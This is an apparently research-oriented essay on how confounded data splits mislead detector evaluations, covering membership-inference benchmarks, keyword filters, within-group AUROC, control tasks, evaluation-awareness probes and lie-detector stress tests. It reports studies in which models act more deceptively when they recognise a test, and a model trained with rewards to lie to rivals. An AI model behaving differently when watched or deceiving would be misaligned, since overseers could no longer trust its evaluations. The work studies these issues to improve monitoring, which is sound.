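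The filter that was meant to make non-members cleaner also made them different from members. The table shows AUROCs for a bag-of-words classifier that Meeus and colleagues trained on the same sources, and for the simple loss attack that Duan and colleagues ran on a 12-billion-parameter model.

| Source | Word counts, no filter | Word counts, default filter | Word counts, strict filter | Loss attack, default filter | Loss attack, strict filter |
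| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 | 0.516 | 0.666 |
| General web pages | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.516 | 0.574 |
| PubMed Central | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| arXiv | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 | 0.527 | 0.787 |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 | 0.678 | 0.878 |

Without a filter, word counts barely separate the two sides, as expected after a random split. With the strict filter, they separate the two sides well on three of the five sources. The attack also performs better on all five sources, even though the model is the same.

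Code files on GitHub repeat the same copyright notices and function definitions, so a filter that removes non-members whose text overlaps with the training data leaves mostly unusual files. The members aren't filtered, so they keep their standard text. Duan and colleagues used the strict filter only as an experiment and advise against building benchmarks this way, but on GitHub even their default filter produced a split that word counts could partly recover.

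On Wikipedia, the loss attack beat word counts by nearly nine points after strict filtering. A simpler explanation than memorisation is that the filter kept the non-members whose phrasing was least like the training data. A model will usually predict such texts less well, even if it has memorised none of the members. A bag-of-words classifier misses much of this difference because it ignores word order.

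*Leak It* (Maricato, August 2026) repeated the blind tests on both benchmarks. On WikiMIA, a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUROC of 0.970. On MIMIR, date detection fell to 0.556, close to chance, but the classifier still reached 0.646. The date result rules out an obvious difference in dates, but the classifier's result means that some other difference in vocabulary remains, probably due in part to GitHub's unusual files. Maricato nevertheless takes the date result as confirmation that the MIMIR split is clean.

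In Maricato's tests on MIMIR, the best conventional attack scored 0.630, slightly below the blind classifier. Maricato also tried attacks that need only the model's written output. One gives the model the start of a document and measures how much of the real continuation the model reproduces. Adding this score to the blind classifier raised the AUROC by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.024, so it may have added nothing.

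### Splits that word counts cannot recover

Many newer benchmarks have the same fault. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it checked.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* why removing duplicates from only one side makes rare documents with near-duplicates more common among non-members. Suppose a corpus contains two nearly identical rare documents. If both land in the training data, removing duplicates there leaves one, but if both land in the test set, a filter that compares test texts only with training texts leaves both. Removing duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it would avoid this, but that is impossible for a model that has already been trained.

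An alternative is to split the data by when the model saw it in training. Some developers publish the shuffled order of the data along with copies of the model saved partway through. Texts used before a copy was saved are members for that copy, and later texts are non-members. The two groups are alike because the order was shuffled. On such a split of the Pile, four blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, none of them significantly better than chance.

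In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) kept an overlap filter but corrected for its effect on vocabulary. They removed any non-member with 20% or more of its 13-word sequences in the training data, then searched for members whose word frequencies matched those of the remaining non-members. They also matched dates and text quality where they could. A bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on all nine kinds of text, while the best attack that used no labels, zlib, averaged 0.68. Much of the attacks' success came from purpose-built sets of maths problems, where the more effective attacks averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else.

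They then replaced the matched members with random ones to see what a careless split would do. On web pages about mathematics, the simple loss attack's AUROC rose by 0.29 and the zlib attack's fell by 0.31. A confound can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one, and a benchmark with such a confound can't reliably rank attacks.

A blind score near 0.5 does not prove that a split is clean, because a better classifier might find a difference that word counts miss. In OLMo-Detect, the non-members still had to contain few phrases from the training data, and matching single words does not undo that selection, so some of the 0.68 may come from the filter. An average score near 0.5 can also hide a few texts that are easy to identify. Meeus and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.534 from word counts on arXiv papers from two consecutive months. On a similar set, Das and colleagues'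 greedy search still caught 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would catch 1%.

### From the benchmark to the detector

A strong blind baseline shows that a high score on the benchmark is not evidence that a detector measures memorisation, because a detector that only looks for dates could score as well. But, as with the naive Bayes result for harmful prompts, the baseline does not show that the detector uses words. On WikiMIA, there is some evidence that it doesn't, because the zlib attack scored 0.690 on the largest model Maricato tested, far below what it could have scored using the words alone.

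Researchers had already met this problem in natural language inference. A classifier that sees only the second sentence of each pair (the hypothesis) can beat chance on common datasets, which suggested that models given both sentences might be ignoring the first (the premise). Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the premise so that the correct answer changed while the clue in the hypothesis stayed the same. The models still used the premise, even when the hypothesis pointed strongly to the old answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on such clues. Whether they do depends on the task and the data, so a partial-input baseline alone can't show whether a model given the full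 input relies on them.

Membership may still be detectable when the baseline is strong. Maricato took 500 training documents that contained an email address or phone number and prompted a model with the text just before it. For 83 of them, the model reproduced the exact address or number in at least one of 32 attempts, but did not do so after unrelated text. Some of these may be guesses, since a name and a company are often enough to work out an email address, and others may come from copies elsewhere in the training data. But guessing is unlikely to explain all 83, and they would barely change an AUROC computed over every document.

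Duan and colleagues set each attack's threshold so that it wrongly flagged as members 10% of Wikipedia articles written after the model's training data ended. They then applied the same thresholds to non-members from the Pile's own test set, which come from the same period as the members. Four attacks wrongly flagged between 22.8% and 35.0% of these. The attacks were therefore responding partly to the period of the text. They did not use dates directly, but they used the model's loss, which tends to be higher on articles about events and terms that did not exist when the model was trained.

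## How to test whether a detector has only learned the filter's words

Six tests can help show whether a detector has learned more than the filter's vocabulary. The table lists them roughly in order of effort.

| Test | What it needs | What counts as a pass | What a pass rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Blind baseline | The texts and the split | The baseline scores about 0.5, or the detector clearly beats it | Simple word counts as the whole explanation |
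| 2. Deleting or masking the terms | Edited copies of the texts | The detector still clearly beats a blind baseline on the edited texts | Term leakage |
| 3. Held-out terms | A list long enough to divide | The detector does about as well on unseen terms as on familiar ones | Memorising individual terms |
| 4. Scoring within groups | True labels for the test set | AUROC is well above 0.5 both with and without a term | A bare check for the terms |
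| 5. Matched or rewritten prompts | New texts in which the term and the property vary separately | The score follows the property, not the term | Any cue that the matching holds constant |
| 6. Fresh test set | New texts, labelled without the word list | The score holds up on randomly drawn texts | Success that depends on the filter's own labels |

### Tests that reuse the original data

On the membership benchmarks, a blind baseline alone showed that high scores meant little. The baseline is worth rerunning on every test set the later steps produce, because each repair to a dataset can add a new difference between the two sides. Word counts don't capture phrasing, so a small language model trained on the same texts is a stricter baseline.

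Deleting the listed terms, as in the seed-word experiments, leaves the related vocabulary in place. It can also give the detector a new cue. If a program replaces each term with a blank, every untrusted text has a blank and no trusted text does, so a detector can use the blanks to separate the two parts as well as it could with the terms. Blanking a similar number of random words in the trusted texts largely fixes this. A fall in the score is still hard to interpret, because the deletion may also have removed the property being detected, for example by taking a backdoor trigger out of a prompt. Methods that score a text token by token can instead leave the text intact and omit the listed terms from the score, as in the virology experiment.

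The Alice and Bob experiments held out names. With a longer list of filter terms, a researcher can train the detector on texts that contain some of the terms and test it on texts that contain the others. As with the names, the normal texts in the test set need held-out terms too. If several terms share a topic, dividing the list at random makes the test too easy, and holding out whole topics is stricter. For example, a detector trained on texts about a "bomb" has already seen much of the vocabulary around "detonator".

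### Scoring within groups

In the worked example of 1,000 prompts, a banned term appears in 180 of the 200 anomalous prompts and 80 of the 800 normal ones, so a word check has an AUROC of 0.90. Suppose a detector catches 80% of anomalies and flags 10% of normal prompts, and these rates are the same for prompts with and without a banned term. Its overall AUROC is ½ (0.80 + 0.90) = 0.85, which is lower than the word check's.

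Scoring the groups separately reverses the ranking of the detector and the word check. Among the 260 prompts with a term, the detector catches 144 of 180 anomalies and flags 8 of 80 normal prompts, for an AUROC of 0.85. Among the 740 without a term, it catches 16 of 20 anomalies and flags 72 of 720 normal prompts, again for an AUROC of 0.85. The word check scores 0.50 in both groups.

One can also compare prompts across the groups. The table gives the AUROC for all four comparisons and each one's share of the 160,000 pairs.

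| Anomalous prompts | Normal prompts | Share of pairs | Word check | Detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a term | With a term | 9% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| No term | No term | 9% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| With a term | No term | 81% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| No term | With a term | 1% | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The overall AUROC is the average of these four values, weighted by their shares. The last row is the most informative because it compares the 20 anomalies without a term to the 80 normal prompts with one, so the word and the property disagree on every prompt. The word check gets all of these pairs wrong. But there are so few of them that the detector could also get them all wrong and lose less than 0.01 in overall AUROC.

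A detector can score well within both groups and still rely heavily on the term. Suppose the detector above also adds a large bonus to the score of any prompt that contains a term. The order of prompts within each group doesn't change, so it still scores 0.85 there. Its overall AUROC rises to 0.963, but the value in the last row falls to 0. Any threshold low enough to catch an anomaly without a term now also flags all 80 normal prompts that contain a term.

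Borkan, Dixon and colleagues found this pattern in an early version of Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier (*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 2019). They tested it on template sentences that mentioned different groups of people. Among sentences containing "homosexual", it separated toxic from harmless with an AUROC of 0.98. Between harmless sentences containing the word and toxic sentences without it, the AUROC was 0.43, so the harmless sentence got the higher toxicity score more often than not. In a later version, built to reduce this bias, this second AUROC was 0.91.

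A word can have a smaller effect on a classifier's scores even when the results of all four comparisons are perfect, so Borkan and colleagues also compared harmless sentences with one another. If a word had no effect, a harmless sentence containing it would outscore one without it half the time. For "black", the later version's results imply that the sentence with the word scored higher about 82% of the time, although that version's AUROC was 1.0 on every comparison of toxic with harmless sentences. A shift like this does no harm at a well-chosen threshold but can cause false alarms at a stricter one.

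Medical statisticians have a way to combine the within-group results into one number. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, explain that pooling patients of different ages can credit a diagnostic test with accuracy that really comes from age. Pooling can also make a test look worse than it is. The adjusted figure is the average of the group AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the positive cases. In the example, this is

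adjusted AUROC = 0.9 × (AUROC with a term) + 0.1 × (AUROC without a term),

which is 0.85 for the detector and 0.50 for the word check. However, a detector that scored 0.85 with a term and 0.50 without one would still get 0.815, so the adjusted figure hides a complete failure on the anomalies that the word list misses. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez advise reporting the separate curves as well where possible.

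A detector can still rely on the filter's words when texts are grouped only by whether they contain any listed term. If most of the anomalies with a term contain "detonator" and most of the normal prompts with one contain "kill", the detector can separate them by recognising which term is present. A separate group for each term avoids this, as in the comparison of dialects among tweets that all contained the same word. If that would leave too few texts per group, a blind baseline trained within each of the broader groups shows how well vocabulary still separates anomalies from normal prompts.

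### Confidence intervals for small groups

The AUROC of 0.85 for prompts without a term is based on 20 anomalies. Catching 16 of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92% for the true detection rate. The interval for the AUROC is roughly 0.74 to 0.91, compared with about 0.80 to 0.89 for prompts with a term, which include 180 anomalies.

The 20 anomalies are therefore enough to show that the detector does better than chance, but not that it works equally well in both groups. A detector whose true detection rate is 80% would catch 14 or fewer of 20 about one time in five. A researcher who saw that result might wrongly conclude that the detector depended on the term. With 80 anomalies, the interval would be about half as wide.

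The 720 normal prompts in the same group do little to reduce the uncertainty, which comes almost entirely from the anomalies. A paper that gives only the total number of test examples can make the most important comparison look much more reliable than it is.

### Control tasks

A trained probe may succeed because it can memorise which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and remembering their tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

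| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the neural network can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence that the activations represent grammar. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the language model's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so probes there may rely on them more.

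A researcher could assign a random label to each of the filter's terms, give that label to every text that contains the term, and train a second probe on those labels. A high score on new texts with the same terms would show that the second probe can detect the terms from the activations, but not that the original probe did so.

Scores on a control task with random tags can mislead. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A representation can encode the identity of each word, so a high control score may reflect the representation as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the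 control task it always has the same tag, so memorisation is the best strategy.

A better control for keyword splits is to shuffle the true labels separately among the texts with a term and among those without one. This preserves the link between the term and the property but removes any other information about the property. In the example, a detector trained on the shuffled labels could still reach 0.90 overall by checking for a term, but it should score about 0.50 within each group. The comparison is especially useful if the researcher has tried many layers and reported the best, since some layer will usually beat 0.50 by luck.

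*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning recover the answer when researchers copy them into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

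### Perfect aliasing

Scoring within groups is impossible if every positive example contains a listed term and no negative example does. Each group then has only one class, so its AUROC is undefined. The word check and a perfect detector give the same output on every text, so neither reanalyzing the data nor adding more examples of the same two kinds can tell them apart. This always happens when a researcher scores a detector against the filter's own labels.

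*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for two labels that agree on every example used to fit a probe. The paper studies a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for detecting the truth and its AUROC for detecting the prescribed answer add up to 1.

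Jayabahu trained a Gemma 2 9B model with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on ally conversations then scored 0.006 on rival conversations, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still encoded the true bit, though a researcher who saw only the first score could easily have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

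When two labels are perfectly aliased in the training data, a probe could learn either one. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In another experiment, two probes classified new ally conversations perfectly, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival conversations. Testing only on held-out ally conversations could not have revealed this difference.

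The remedy is to add examples that the filter mislabels, either normal texts that contain a listed term or anomalous texts that don't. Normal texts with a term are usually easier to find, because researchers can search for the term and check the results. These texts test whether the detector raises false alarms because of the term. Testing whether it also finds anomalies that the filter misses requires anomalous texts without a term.

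The new kind of example may not have caused all of the improvement in Jayabahu's comparison, since the mixed training set was also about twice as large. The comparison also needed labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying would not have. Because the prompt stated the bit outright, the successful probe may have been detecting a retained copy of the prompt.

### Matched and rewritten prompts

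Researchers can create the missing combinations by writing pairs of prompts or rewriting existing ones, as several studies of harmful requests did. The main risk is that rewriting also changes something else. Using the same rewriting process on both classes helps, because any style it introduces then appears in both.

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write seven versions of each of 371 role-play prompts, with the aim of making them look less like tests and more like ordinary use. They kept the version of each prompt that a probe for evaluation awareness rated most like ordinary use. The share of prompts above the probe's threshold rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, compared with 15.1% after random changes. Because the same probe selected the rewrites, the rise shows that its score can be changed, not that the new prompts are more realistic.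 The new prompts were also about 6% shorter.

After the rewriting, six language models gave deceptive answers about 25 percentage points less often on average. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the models no longer recognising that they were being tested, and they checked all the rewrites by hand for changes of meaning. But in one published example, the original tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, while in the rewrite a user asks how to damage the colleague's reputation. A model could comply with the first request and refuse the second for reasons unrelated to testing.

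### Crossed designs for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Probes for it can learn the format of a prompt instead of its purpose, much as probes trained on a keyword split can learn the filter's words, because test questions usually come from benchmarks with a fixed format and real requests come from chat logs. A crossed design separates format from purpose by including every combination of the two.

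Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such a design with four sets of prompts:

- benchmark questions in their usual format
- opening lines from a test of dialogue reasoning, which look like casual conversation
- ordinary requests from chat logs
- chat requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions

The benchmark questions were originally more than twice as long as the chat requests, so she selected chat requests with a matching distribution of lengths. She trained one probe on only benchmark questions and chat requests, the usual contrast, and another on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

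| Prompts | Purpose | Usual training | Training on all four sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a test | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests in benchmark format | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe responded almost entirely to format. It was right about 51% of the time, averaged over the four sets. Rewriting chat requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect on it, which shows that it was responding to layout rather than tone.

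At first, some of the rewritten requests included an answer written by the language model, and the usual probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. The figure rose to 94–95% once Devbunova removed those answers, which had made the effect look smaller than it was.

Training on all four sets raised the average to about 98%, but this is weaker evidence that the probe recognises a test. The test items and the real requests still came from different collections, so the probe could have learned their subject matter. The casual test lines were also shorter than the other prompts. A single opening line of dialogue may also give a model no reason to think it is being tested, which Devbunova partly acknowledges by calling this set a proxy.

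In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) avoided differences in subject matter by putting identical tasks inside different introductions. He wrote six introductions that announced a test and six that suggested real use, then combined them into 36 pairs. For each pair, he subtracted the model's average activations under one introduction from those under the other, and used the resulting direction to score an existing set of 400 test and real-use prompts.

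Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, changing only the wording of the introduction moved the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size from −0.988 to +0.939. The wording should hardly matter if the direction captured awareness of being tested. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the score rises with size, and both results fall within this range. Extreme correlations are common with only four models, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores.

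The scoring set was also confounded, since a word-count classifier separated its two sides with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël then randomly swapped the labels used to build one earlier study's directions, which removed any information about testing. The resulting directions still reached 70–116% of the published scores, partly because the published method reports the layer where the AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction, so chance differences raise the score.

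Some signal remained. About 27% of the variation in Noël's directions was common to all 36 pairs. In the other earlier study, the correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after he corrected for choosing the best layer, though he could not apply the stricter shuffled-label check there. He estimates that a fair comparison between models would need about nine pairs of introductions, assuming the models really differ as much as the published scores suggest.

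Matching the training prompts is not enough if the test prompts still differ. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair addressed to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They tested the probes on chat logs and an honesty benchmark. The best layer scored above 0.7 in all six models, and random directions did worse. This shows that not just any direction separates the test prompts, but the probes could still be responding to benchmark format. A crossed test set, in which format varies independently of whether the prompt is from a real user or an evaluation, would check this.

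### Lie detectors under a shared prompt

The same methods exposed serious problems in lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three language models. Each model answered factual questions truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant would normally say, even if the character believed it.

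A detector could identify every lie in this dataset from the opening instructions alone, because only the characters lie. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character's instructions and scored them again. This is scoring within groups, with the answers grouped by instructions instead of by the banned term.

They also built three test sets in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

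- Likelihood: earlier examples reward false answers, so the model considers a false answer more probable.
- Belief: the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: only the false answer follows a formatting instruction.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B and a selection of probes, described by what the researchers trained them on.

| Training data | Original instructions | Shared instructions | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
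| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The new probe's mixed data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

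The first four probes look about equally good under the original instructions. With shared instructions, their performance differs sharply, and two fall below chance. Those two were trained on data in which the lies came with instructions to lie. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three additional tests.

The new probe's training data included questions whose instructions called for a wrong answer, so the probe could not use obedience as a sign of truth. Its perfect scores on the three additional tests are therefore unsurprising, as the researchers say. Its score of 0.976 under shared instructions is better evidence, because the 15 characters did not appear in its training data.

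A probe can pass tests for known confounds and still fail elsewhere. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly 1 on all three additional tests but only 0.171 under shared instructions. Conversely, on Llama, the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt almost completely failed the compliance test but scored 0.901 under shared instructions, where telling the truth also meant disobeying. Following a formatting rule and staying in character evidently affect the probe differently, so a single test of "compliance" covers only one version of the confound.

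### A fresh test set

New labels are most useful when the texts come from a random sample and the people labelling them don't know what the filter or the detector decided. Wiegand and colleagues partly met these conditions by collecting new tweets about football using topic words that were not on the original list.

Random sampling takes a lot of labeling among prompts without a filter term, which matter most for this test. In the worked example, only 20 of the 740 prompts without a term are anomalous, so a researcher would have to label about 3,000 such prompts to find 80 anomalies. Using another word list to find candidates would reintroduce the original problem, and choosing prompts with high detector scores would miss the anomalies that the detector overlooks. The researcher can sample more heavily from one side of the filter if they draw at random within each side and adjust the totals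 afterwards.

The labels can still share the filter's mistakes, because people may react to a slur or a dialect much as a word list does, as they did in the abuse datasets. If the property concerns a model's behaviour, the researcher has to run the model and examine what it does, not just read the prompt. An anomaly that leaves the output unchanged is even harder to label, and for now the most reliable labels come from models in which researchers have planted the behaviour.

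A random sample also shows how many of the detector's alarms would be correct, which the AUROC does not. In the worked example, the detector has an AUROC of 0.85 in both groups, but 144 of its 152 alarms (95%) are correct in the group with a banned term and only 16 of 88 (18%) in the group without one, because anomalies are much rarer there.
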